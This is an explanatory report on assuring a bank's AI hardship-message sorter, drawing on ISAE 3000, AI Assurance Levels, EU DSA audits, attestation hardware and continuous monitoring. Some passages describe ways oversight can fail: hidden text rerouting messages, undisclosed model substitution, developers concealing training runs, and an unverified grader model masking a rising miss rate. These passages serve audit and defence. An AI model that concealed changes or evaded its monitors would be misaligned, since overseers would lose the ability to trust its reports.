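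Engagement risk also covers only the error of approving a false claim, not the error of rejecting a true one. A firm that rejected every sorter would never approve a false claim, but it would be no use to a bank whose sorter was good.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for leading developers. At the higher levels, auditors get more access and take less on trust.

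| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system through its programming interface; some internal information | In three weeks, no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
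| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; safety cases; staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
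| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all such developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, it described only AAL-1 as achievable immediately. It projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 and that the top two levels might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. Its cost estimates, described as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two.

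The levels are meant to rule out what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor's conclusion about the part examined is correct but doesn't hold for the whole. At the bank, the firm might approve the app's sorter while a less careful version handles email. It might test the sorter with the "can't pay" rule on, and someone might later turn the rule off. Or the sorter and the manual queue might each work alone but lose messages in the handover. In their fourth example, a company protects its public product well but leaves the model itself easy to steal.

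ISAE 3000's two levels differ in how much work the assessor does on a given claim. The AALs also widen the subject from one system to the whole company, and drop the assumption that the company is honest. This makes sense for a developer, whose greatest risk may be a model that outsiders have never heard of. It suits the bank less well, because the board wants high confidence in a narrow claim about one sorter, and inspecting the rest of the bank's work would add little to that confidence. A vendor's AAL-2 report could support a step in the bank's argument, but it would contain no figure for missed hardship messages.

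### The Digital Services Act audits

The European Union has tried reasonable assurance on a large scale. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires reasonable assurance, which it describes as "high but not absolute". The regulation uses the accountants' three kinds of risk, but its definition of audit risk includes wrongly failing a platform as well as wrongly passing one. Brown, whose firm lobbied for this approach, reports that the Commission took ISAE 3000 as its benchmark.

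Auditors reach a positive, positive with comments or negative conclusion on the platform's compliance with each legal obligation. Nineteen providers published first-round reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). A second-round report published by X, formerly Twitter, (2025) includes both the auditor's report and a statement by management.

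KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits, which included 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Yet 79% of the conclusions on individual obligations were positive and only 6% were negative, compared with 72% and 11% a year earlier. Most overall opinions were still negative because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would avoid a negative opinion only about 1 time in 22. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a platform with one late report from a platform with serious failings.

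Auditors also treated similar facts differently. X had no negative conclusion on any obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no opinion for the same reason. Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative conclusion in the first round but had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. Part of that change may come from how conclusions were counted, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law and KPMG applied it to every obligation under that article.

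The criteria are a bigger problem. Under the European Commission's rules, auditors base them on the benchmarks that each platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks is poor, the result is "positive with comments". Under that rule, a bank that had set itself a limit of 1 miss in 50 could miss 1 hardship message in 60 and still pass.

The rules on testing also leave a gap, because auditors must always test a platform's internal controls but have to test its algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. The preamble, however, recommends that methods for auditing algorithms include tests.

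In the first round of DSA audits, auditors assessing systemic risks, such as a platform's effects on fundamental rights, mostly examined procedures. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes them checking that a platform had documented a risk assessment and linked each risk to a mitigation. Most conclusions were positive, and X was the only platform to receive any negative ones. The auditors of four providers under investigation declined to give an opinion.

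The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the value of a first-round audit of recommendation algorithms depended on which firm did it and how the firm defined key terms. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined audits of the rules on profiling minors, explaining recommendations and targeting advertisements with sensitive data, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. Brown's explanation is that auditors knew how to check a process but largely lacked criteria for how an algorithm should behave, so each firm built its own from the text of the law. The second round produced no negative conclusions on recommendation systems, although KPMG still found that platforms explained too little about how they weight different factors. Because firms built their own criteria, the rise from 72% to 79% positive conclusions is weak evidence that the algorithms improved.

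### What an ISO certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, not how one system behaves. In *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), a conference report by the English accountancy institute ICAEW, Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI) likewise distinguishes certification of organisations from testing of products. An accreditation body such as UKAS checks the work of certifiers such as BSI.

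A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for auditing these management systems. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in the KPMG magazine Compact, points out that the standard doesn't cover assurance of individual AI systems. It is also not yet aligned with ISAE 3000. The bank's certificate would give the outside firm evidence about control risk, because a bank that retests the sorter after every change is more likely to notice that its own figure is wrong.

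### Whether accounting lacks only the criteria

Brown thinks AI assurance mainly lacks suitable criteria, because accountants have settled the rest. ICAEW quotes Mark Cankett, a partner at Deloitte (which also sells assurance), who agrees that much of what accountants have built will carry over to AI. Compact goes further, arguing that auditors can start without waiting for AI standards, by examining the controls around a system and testing its behaviour directly.

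Compact's example shows how much the conclusion depends on the criteria. In it, an auditor has to evaluate how a fictional app that decides on loans defines and measures fairness. The example sets no limit on unequal treatment, so two competent auditors could examine the same app and disagree about whether it passed. The bank avoided this problem with its sorter by writing down a definition of hardship and a limit of 1 in 1,000.

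Even with good criteria, the outside firm would need methods that ISAE 3000 doesn't supply. It has to know how many messages to sample and establish that the model it tested is the one answering customers. ISAE 3000 requires the firm to qualify its conclusion, disclaim one or withdraw if it can't get enough evidence, but doesn't explain how to get evidence from a language model. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build a statistical signature of the model they examined and compare it with the model in use. The firm also needs people who understand both statistics and assurance, and according to Brown, people with one of these skills often lack the other.

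Brown lists methods and skills among the remaining gaps, so he disagrees with Brundage and colleagues less than it first appears. He objects mainly to people reinventing the rules on independence and reporting, and he is probably right about that, since the sorter doesn't require new ones. The case for going beyond the accounting framework is stronger for developers of the most capable models, because a developer might hide an entire training run, and a signed statement that it has disclosed everything would not reveal it. A bank would find it much harder to hide 2,000 hardship messages a month from an assessor with access to the inbox.

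The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which wrote ISAE 3000, could develop a more specific standard for AI, as it has done for sustainability reports. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), updated in March, contains no such project. The closest item is a plan to gather information on assurance for other specific subjects, and its only example is the digital tagging of company reports. The board also wants to know how close these subjects are to general company reporting, and therefore to its remit, which may make it less likely to write a standard covering a system like a bank's message sorter.

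The board's current work on AI mostly concerns accountants' own use of it. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) covers technology in audits and in companies' financial reporting. It notes that the board's standards don't provide for continuous auditing, and gives that issue low priority. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) describes eight meetings, with more than 240 participants, on using AI in audit and assurance work. The IAASB plans to publish guides on firms' use of technology until the summer of 2027. Supporters of a standard for assuring AI systems may have a better chance with the board's strategy for 2028 to 2031, for which the IAASB (2026) has approved a survey of stakeholders.

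## What a signed assurance statement would contain

The outside firm has finished its work, and the board wants one signed document that sets out the claim about the sorter, the firm's conclusion and who answers for each. APRA prescribes no form for this document. In its April 2026 letter to the industry on AI, APRA asked banks for effective assurance but did not specify how to report the result. When it released the letter, it said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, lists what an assurance report must include but leaves the layout to the assessor, so the bank has to write its own statement.

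### What existing reports include

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3000 requires the assessor to report in writing. A badge on the bank's website is acceptable only if readers can easily get the written report behind it. The report must have an addressee and a title that identifies it as an independent assurance report. It must state the subject, the criteria, the level of assurance and any significant limits on what the measurement can show. It must also set out who is responsible for what, summarise the work, and state that the firm followed the standard and met the profession's rules on quality control and ethics. It must include the conclusion, a signature, the date and the assessor's location. If the bank wrote its criteria for one purpose, the report must include a warning that the results may not suit another.

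Companies that provide payroll or cloud services often give customers a report on their own controls, such as a SOC 2 report. It normally contains management's written assertion about the controls and a separate opinion from an auditor. Many of these reports also list controls that the customer has to operate. For example, the sorter's vendor might assume in its report that the bank tests each update before using it. If the bank doesn't, the report gives it much less assurance than it seems to.

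Kim and colleagues wrote a report template for AI. It has sections for scope, opinion, basis and recommendations, and the assessors list everyone they interviewed and everything they reviewed. The opinion rates the whole system, and each of five stages of its life, from 1 to 4. These ratings are based on about 80 smaller ones, and the overall rating is that of the weakest stage. A sorter that missed almost nothing would still get the second-lowest rating if its team kept no record of their modelling decisions. The template has no field for a tolerance, an expiry date or a signature.

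### Why the bank needs each field

ISAE 3000 requires the report to identify its subject but doesn't mention software versions. The bank's statement has to list the model's settings as well as the version number, because someone could turn off the "can't pay" rule or rewrite the model's instructions without changing the number. It should also say who handles anything it excludes. For example, messages with photographs bypass the sorter, and if the statement merely excluded them, the board might never ask whether anyone reads them.

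The statement needs to say who approved the tolerance and when, so that readers can check that the board set it before the test. The dates would show if the data team had found a few misses and then persuaded a manager to relax the tolerance. The bank also has to attach its definition of hardship, since the definition doesn't come from a law or recognised body and readers can't look it up elsewhere.

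ISAE 3000 calls for an informative summary of the work, one that is neither ambiguous nor "overstated or embellished". It doesn't require sample sizes, but without them the board can't distinguish a test of 300 messages from one of 3,000. Test dates also matter, because a test run before the latest change to the instructions is evidence about a different system.

The statement should list every failure the firm knows about, because the board can't sensibly accept a risk that nobody has described to it. ISAE 3000 doesn't require this list when the firm's conclusion is clean. The statement should set out its assumptions alongside the failures, specifically enough that someone would notice if one stopped being true. Where possible, it should express the remaining risk as a number of customers.

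The conclusion is difficult to word because the firm signs in December and the claim runs from January to June. Under ISAE 3000, a conclusion about a process normally covers only the period the assessor examined, not how the process will work later. The standard does allow an opinion that a forecast is "properly prepared" on stated criteria, which is different from an opinion that it will come true. The firm can therefore give one opinion on the test result and another on how the bank prepared its forecast.

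Finally, the statement needs an end date and a list of events that would end it sooner. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* rejects static certificates in favour of a continuous signal, in which software turns evidence from many tools into passes and fails and combines them into a status for each claim. This signal could reveal a change within hours, but it doesn't show who accepted the risk that 12 customers will wait too long for help, so the bank also needs a signed statement.

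### A specimen

To keep the specimen short, suppose the bank has removed the manual queue and now sends every message the sorter is unsure about straight to the specialists. In the last column, "template" means Kim and colleagues' report template. "Inferred" means that neither the template nor ISAE 3000 requires the entry, but it follows from what the board needs to know.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
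|---|---|---|
| Title and addressee | Independent assurance report on the hardship-message sorter, for the board risk committee | ISAE 3000 |
| System | Message sorter, version 4.2, with the instructions of 12 October 2026 and the "can't pay" rule on | System: ISAE 3000, template. Version and settings: inferred |
| Use | Messages that personal customers write in English in the app. The bank wrote its criteria for this use, and the results may not suit another | ISAE 3000 |
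| Exclusions | Messages with photographs, which staff sort by hand; deliberate attacks | Inferred |
| Stated risk | A hardship message does not reach the specialists by the end of the next working day | Inferred |
| Tolerance | At most 1 hardship message in 1,000, which the board approved on 14 September 2026 | Inferred |
| Management's claim | Version 4.2 met the tolerance in testing, at 95% confidence, and will stay within it from 1 January to 30 June 2027 | ISAE 3000 |
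| Criteria | The bank's definition of hardship of 14 September 2026 (attached), as two trained readers apply it | ISAE 3000 |
| Work and evidence | **Data team, 9–13 November 2026:** 2,995 hardship messages, which staff found by reading all 300,000 messages from 1 July to 15 August; no misses. **Firm, 16 November–4 December:** reread 20,000 of the 300,000; ran version 4.2 on 20,000 random messages from October, of which 200 showed hardship, with no misses; traced 60 messages from the app to a specialist's screen | Summary: ISAE 3000, template. Dates and sample sizes: inferred |
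| Known failures | Hidden text can send a message to marketing, and the bank has not fixed this. Last year the sorter missed 12 of 600 hardship messages from customers who used a translation app. Version 4.2 missed none of 75, too few to show that the problem has gone | Inferred |
| Assumptions | Customers write much as they did from July to October. Translated messages stay near 2.5% of the total. The vendor does not change the model without changing its version number | Inferred |
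| Limitations | The test does not count hardship messages that both readers overlooked. A sorter exactly at the limit had a 5% chance of passing | ISAE 3000 |
| Remaining risk | Up to 12 of about 12,000 hardship messages may go astray within the tolerance, and attacks could add to them | Inferred |
| Responsibilities and rules | The head of customer service answers for the sorter, the data team for the measurement and the firm for its conclusion. The firm followed ISAE 3000 and complies with the accounting profession's rules on quality control and ethics, including independence | ISAE 3000 |
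| Level of assurance | Reasonable | ISAE 3000 |
| Conclusion | In our opinion, the bank has fairly stated the test result in all material respects, and has properly prepared its forecast on the criteria and assumptions above. We give no opinion on whether the forecast will come true | ISAE 3000, template |
| End of validity | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the system changes or an assumption fails | Inferred |
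| Signatures | Head of customer service, for the claim, 7 December 2026. The firm, for the conclusion, Sydney, 9 December. Chair of the board risk committee, for accepting the remaining risk, 11 December | Firm's signature, date and place: ISAE 3000. Others: inferred |

The entry on translated messages shows why the statement needs a field for known failures. A sorter that still missed 1 in 50 of those messages would have about a 22% chance of missing none out of 75. Even if the firm reaches a clean conclusion on the overall rate, the board can decide that a person should read every translated message.

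### A defective version

The bank's marketing department might prefer something shorter:

> **AI Safety Certificate**
>
> Our AI message assistant is in substantial compliance with leading standards for responsible AI. It sorts customer messages with 99.9% accuracy. A leading independent firm reviewed the assistant by reference to ISAE 3000 and found no material issues. The bank has accepted all remaining risks.
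>
> *Chief Digital Officer (digital signature valid)*

All of this could be true of a sorter that misses 1 in 10 hardship messages, because the accuracy figure covers all kinds of messages.

Two of the phrases closely match ISAE 3000's examples of wording that may mislead. "In substantial compliance" doesn't tell readers which requirements the system fails, and a firm that worked "by reference to" the standard may not have followed it. "Found no material issues" sounds like limited assurance, but the certificate doesn't state a level of assurance. The firm would have had to explain in a limited assurance report that it did less work than for reasonable assurance and that readers therefore get substantially less assurance. The bank hasn't named the firm or linked to its report, so readers can't find out what the firm examined.

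The certificate has no version or date, so it could still be on the website in 2029, after the model has been replaced three times. The bank has accepted "all remaining risks" without listing any. The same executive makes the claim, reports the firm's conclusion and accepts the risk, and may well be the person who most wants the project to go ahead.

### Three signatures

The head of customer service signs the claim and is responsible for its honesty and completeness. Under ISAE 3000, the firm can't date its report until it has evidence that people with the authority to do so have taken responsibility for the claim. Management's written confirmations must be dated as close as practicable to the report's date, but not after it. These confirmations are necessary evidence but never enough on their own, so the firm must still check the labels even if a manager writes that "we checked the labels".

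The firm is responsible only for its conclusion. It doesn't run the sorter or have a say in whether 1 in 1,000 is the right limit. It has no duty to keep testing after it signs, but it has to respond if it later learns something that might have changed the report. Suppose a debt charity shows the firm in January that some of the October messages never reached the specialists. If that might have changed the report, the firm could respond by discussing it with the bank, for example.

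The chair of the risk committee accepts the remaining risk, a step ISAE 3000 doesn't cover. The chair answers for the decision to use the sorter, knowing that about a dozen customers may be left waiting. The firm can't make that decision, because it would then have a stake in the system it assesses. The head of customer service shouldn't make it alone, because that division gets the savings from the sorter. The chair must sign last, because accepting the risk before reading the firm's conclusion would make the firm's work pointless.

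#### The annual declaration to APRA

Australian bank boards already sign a related document every year. Under *CPS 220 Risk Management* (2019), a standard set by the regulator APRA, the chairs of the board and its risk committee sign a declaration to APRA within three or four months of the bank's annual balance date, depending on the type of institution. The board declares, among other things, that "to the best of its knowledge and having made appropriate enquiries", the bank's risk systems suit its size and business and its controls work effectively, in all material respects. If the bank has significantly breached its risk framework, the board must qualify the declaration, describe the cause and set out the remedy.

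The bank makes this declaration about itself, and no assessor signs it. The standard separately requires an annual audit review of the framework and a broader independent review at least every three years. The declaration covers the whole framework, so the two chairs could truthfully sign it in a year when the sorter exceeded its limit, provided the breach wasn't significant. But they could treat the sorter's assurance statement as one of their "appropriate enquiries". The rule on qualifications is worth copying because it gives the head of customer service an alternative to signing a partly wrong claim or refusing to sign.

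#### The Financial Accountability Regime

The Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) makes senior people at Australian financial firms personally accountable and has applied to banks since March 2024. APRA runs it jointly with the conduct regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). APRA and ASIC's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), a draft revision of their guidance, sets out the duties of "accountable persons", who are directors and the most senior executives. They have to act with honesty, integrity, skill, care and diligence, deal openly with the regulators, and take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of certain laws and harm to the bank's prudential standing.

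These duties apply whether or not anyone signs a statement about the sorter. The people who hold them must together cover all of the bank's operations, so an accountable person is already responsible for the area that uses the sorter. That person may not be the head of customer service, because APRA and ASIC warn that registering a very large number of less senior people may dilute accountability. If the head of customer service is too junior to be registered, the statement should also name the registered executive responsible for that area.

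The FAR requires accountable people to take reasonable steps, but not to prevent every failure. An executive who read a statement like the specimen, questioned the entry on translated messages and acted on the answer would have good evidence of such steps, while one who relied on the marketing department's certificate would have very little. According to AICD, the Australian company directors' institute, the regime imposes no direct personal civil liability, but the regulators can disqualify an accountable person for a breach.

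### What a cryptographic signature adds

The firm can also sign the finished file cryptographically. Software first reduces the file to a short string called a digest, or hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. It then combines the digest with a private key that only the firm should hold to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the firm's public key.

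A valid signature shows that someone with the firm's key signed exactly this file. If a salesperson later changes the tolerance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the signature check fails. But the signature is not evidence that the claim is true. The firm could sign a false statement, and anyone who stole its key could sign statements in its name.

A digest can also identify a model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) once at start-up, so that every later record refers to that exact model. The weights are only part of the sorter, so their digest would stay the same if someone turned off the "can't pay" rule. The system also ties each output to its inputs and to the model's standing instructions, but the bank would need to add the code for its own rule.

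If the sorter runs on the vendor's computers, the bank still has to trust the vendor, who could send the digest of version 4.2 and run a cheaper model.

### Tests in trusted hardware

Special hardware can make that kind of substitution much harder. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a computer. The hardware encrypts their memory and prevents even the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. When an environment starts, the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded, and an outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. This process is called attestation.

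Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such an environment to run AI safety tests. Their method has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the environment, the vendor makes a compressed version inside it. A signed record links the compressed version to the original.
2. **Test.** The vendor uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data. The environment hashes all of them, runs the test and signs a record that ties the hashes to the result. A public log stores the record.
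3. **Use.** When the vendor later loads a model to serve customers, the environment compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each customer receives an answer with a signed record that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

This would suit the bank, because the vendor wouldn't see messages from the bank's customers and the bank wouldn't see the vendor's weights. The specimen's evidence field could then include the hashes and a link to the log.

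The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without the protection. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the unprotected chip. The bank's test would still be affordable. At 200 tokens per message, the 2,995 messages would take nearly four days and cost about $35.

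Compression is a more serious problem for the bank. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge benchmark. The full model answered 58.9% correctly, but the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. Schnabl and colleagues treat a test of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the full one. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, an approximation isn't good enough, so the bank would have to test the version it uses.

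Newer hardware has removed much of the overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip that can attest to evaluations, fine-tuning and chat sessions. Common operations took less than 11% longer than the same work in a protected environment alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of the protection itself at under 7% for a small Llama model and close to zero for a larger one. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the technology as limited to one graphics chip at a time. The August paper on Blackwell chips describes protected systems that use several chips and encrypt the links between them.

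Commercial services already offer parts of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in trusted hardware and publishes its approved versions of the model, supporting software and standing instructions. A bank using such a service could check whether the approved version was the one its assessor had tested.

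Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose whom to believe, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the test data. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate against a deployer with a state's capabilities. This is a serious weakness for treaties between governments, but it matters much less for a bank and its software vendor.

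The bank is more likely to make a mistake in choosing the test messages. If staff had found all 2,995 by searching the archive for the word "hardship", the hardware would still have signed the result.

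## Keeping the conclusion valid when the system changes

The bank's assurance statement covers January to June. Suppose the vendor updates the model in February, and by March more customers are using a chatbot to write their messages. The firm's conclusion was sound when it signed the statement in December, but the board may now be relying on evidence about the old model and a different mix of messages.

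### How a conclusion goes stale

Some changes to the system require a new claim, while others only weaken the evidence for the existing one. The claim specifies version 4.2, the instructions of 12 October and the "can't pay" rule. If the vendor releases version 4.3 or a manager rewrites the instructions, the claim no longer describes the system in use, and the bank needs a new one. The bank also needs a new claim if it gives the sorter a new tool, such as access to account balances, or starts using it for small-business emails. Instructions can also change without proper approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions for the chatbot Grok reached users of X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

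If the vendor changes the model but keeps the version number, the claim's wording doesn't change, but the test results come from a model that is no longer in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with aircraft software, which stays the same after certification.

Changes in how customers write can also weaken the evidence. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reported that people were using AI to write their complaints to the Irish regulator, which asked them to keep submissions short. *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (Buck, 2026) describes long, authoritative-looking complaints that may contain little evidence. A bank customer who once wrote two lines about the rent may now send two pages that don't mention it until the sixth paragraph.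 The claim still covers that message, but the bank's test set may contain few like it.

Staff may also come to rely on the sorter more. In its first months, the payments team expects mistakes and forwards stray hardship messages the same day, so they still reach the specialists in time. After a good quarter, the team stops looking. If it used to forward half of the messages the sorter misfiled, the live miss rate doubles although the sorter hasn't changed. The log of rerouted messages also gets shorter, which a manager could mistake for an improvement. A test of the sorter alone would still be valid, but live results from the first quarter would understate the current miss rate.

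### Continuous assessment under ETSI TS 104 008

A European standards body has specified a way to keep evidence current. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, replaces the occasional audit with a largely automated cycle. ETSI offers it as one way to meet the EU's AI Act, which does not require this method. At the bank, it would work as follows:

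1. **Scoping.** The bank collects the requirements that apply to the sorter from laws, standards and its own policies. If they conflict, the law comes first and internal policy last.
2. **Turning requirements into measurements.** For each requirement, the bank identifies the risk and chooses a metric, a threshold, a method and a frequency. It might measure misses per 1,000 hardship messages, with a limit of 1, every week and after every release. It has to justify the threshold by the way it uses the system.
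3. **Evidence.** Software collects logs and samples and calculates the metric.
4. **Analysis.** The software compares the result with the threshold and records any breach.
5. **Reporting.** The bank updates the sorter's status and withdraws or adjusts it if the result is outside the limit.
6. **Follow-up.** Staff fix the problem, and the next cycle shows whether the fix worked.

The people who will rely on the results approve the measurements before the cycle starts, and again only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements. The last four steps repeat on a schedule, after each new release, and in response to events such as a security anomaly or a marked change in the incoming data.

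ETSI allows three modes, which differ in who judges the results. In **self-assessment**, the bank reviews its own report and records the status, so the board gets little more than the data team's opinion. In **third-party assessment**, an outside body verifies or formally accepts the bank's scope and measurements, then draws its own conclusion from the evidence. In **certification**, an accredited body audits a report from either of the other modes and issues or withdraws a certificate. ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that software could renew or revoke as new data arrive. In all three modes the bank supplies the evidence, so an outsider who looked only at the data feed would not learn about messages that never entered it.

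One of ETSI's worked examples resembles the bank's case. A fictional assistant summarises customers' support tickets, and at most 0.5% of its outputs and log entries may contain personal data. The sample report gives a rate of 0.3% and a "pass", but no sample size. If the figure came from 3 leaks in 1,000 outputs, the true rate could be almost 0.8% at 95% confidence. ETSI's rules require users to identify sources of uncertainty in their measurements, so the bank should report how many hardship messages it used to calculate each figure.

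### How soon the bank would notice a change

The sorter handles about 46,000 messages a week, of which 460 concern hardship. Staff would need more than 380 hours a week to read every message. Suppose they instead read a random 10,000 each week, which takes 83 hours and yields about 100 hardship messages. One miss in 100 is a rate of 10 in 1,000, so a single week's rate is too erratic to use. The bank therefore combines the results from the latest 13 weeks, which cover about 1,300 hardship messages, and sets a warning level of 0.75 misses in 1,000, below its tolerance of 1. A single miss in 13 weeks is a rate of 0.77 in 1,000, which triggers the warning.

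Now suppose the true rate rises from 1 to 3 in 1,000. The chance that a week's sample contains at least one miss is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

The average wait is 1 divided by 0.26, or almost four weeks. The bank would have to wait ten weeks to have a 95% chance of noticing. By then the sorter would have missed about 14 live hardship messages, more than the 12 allowed for the whole half-year.

At the old rate of 1 in 1,000, the weekly chance of a warning is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. The bank would therefore get about five false alarms a year from a sorter that was still at its limit. It could have fewer by applying the same warning level to 26 weeks of samples, which would take two misses to reach. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the count starts at zero and restarts after each warning:

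| Rule | Average delay after a rise to 3 in 1,000 | Live misses in that time | False alarms at 1 in 1,000 | False alarms at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 13 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 | 5 a year | 1 every 2 years |
| 2 misses in 26 weeks | 7 weeks | 10 | 2 or 3 a year | 1 every 10 years |

If the bank sorts messages by hand for a week after each warning, at $40 an hour, a false alarm costs about $15,000. Five a year cost $75,000, and after investigating five, staff may not take the next warning seriously. The 26-week rule would halve that cost, but about five more customers would be left waiting each time the sorter got worse. The bank could instead keep the faster rule and start with a cheaper response, such as rerunning its stored test messages overnight.

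Some of the assumptions behind the claim are much quicker to check than the miss rate. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to track measurements that could show a safety claim failing in operation. For the bank, one such measurement is the share of messages that come through a translation app, which the statement assumes will stay near 2.5%. That is about 165 of 6,600 messages on a typical day, so a jump to 330 would be obvious the same day, without anyone labelling a message.

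The bank would still have to choose the right threshold. In another of its examples, ETSI uses the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of how far data have shifted. It compares each category's original share, *e*, with its current share, *a*:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

The example treats an index below 0.1 as stable and raises an alarm above 0.2. If the translated share doubles from 2.5% to 5%, the index is 0.018, so the change would count as stable under a conventional threshold. But if the share doubled in the same way among hardship messages, and the sorter still missed translated ones at last year's rate, the sorter would exceed its tolerance.

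### Who checks the monitor

Reading 10,000 messages a week costs the bank more than $170,000 a year, so it may want a second language model to read the whole inbox and flag likely misses for staff. Suppose this grader catches 90% of misses, so a true rate of 1 in 1,000 is recorded as 0.9 in 1,000. Then the vendor updates both models, and the sorter now misses 3 in 1,000 while the grader catches only 20% of those misses. The recorded rate falls to 0.6 in 1,000, and the sorter appears to have improved.

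APRA has criticised firms that rely on point-in-time and sample-based methods. In *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, Brown (2026) agrees that an audit in March may be of little use by September, but argues that continuous monitoring only moves the point-in-time work from the system to the monitor. He argues that nobody can verify an AI system by checking it against itself or against another unverified AI system, which he calls the bootstrapping problem. An independent professional therefore has to examine whether the metrics measure the right thing, whether the thresholds are defensible and whether the firm has the skills to run the monitor, and must repeat this work at set intervals and after any material change. Brown points out that ETSI's method also begins with a formal approval and requires an outside assessor to verify or accept the measurements.

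His firm sells this kind of assessment. The grader example supports his main point, but it shows only that someone has to check the monitor by independent means, not that an outside firm has to do it. The bank's internal audit team could test the grader every month with planted misses. An outside assessor becomes more useful when a supervisor or customer has to rely on the figures. The assessor's conclusion about the monitor can also become outdated, for example when the vendor updates the grader.

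*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* argues for automated evidence on the grounds that there are too few auditors, and too little time, to review AI agents one by one when agents can start copies of themselves. It cites the precedent of cybersecurity, where firms moved from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring of their controls. Direct evidence for this approach is thin. The framework did well on a benchmark introduced in the same paper, but that benchmark measures whether a framework is set up for continuous monitoring, not whether it catches failures.

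The bank's own figures are a better argument for automation. If an assessor visits once a year, a change at a random date goes unnoticed for six months on average. At 3 misses in 1,000, the system would miss 36 hardship messages before anyone noticed, compared with about 5 under the weekly sample. Automated checks can replace much of the repeated testing between visits and could detect a new version the same night.

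Software that repeats the measurements every week can't replace the judgement that went into them. If the bank's definition of hardship leaves out customers who ask to skip a single payment, the software will leave them out every time. It also can't decide for the board that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Events that should suspend the statement

Nobody should rely on a statement while it is suspended, but the sorter can keep running if staff check its work. The bank should agree on the triggers before launch, because a manager with a deadline will be tempted to call any update minor.

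| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, new instructions or a disabled rule | Suspend; test the new configuration and issue a new statement |
| Signs of an undisclosed model change | Suspend until the bank has rerun its tests and questioned the vendor |
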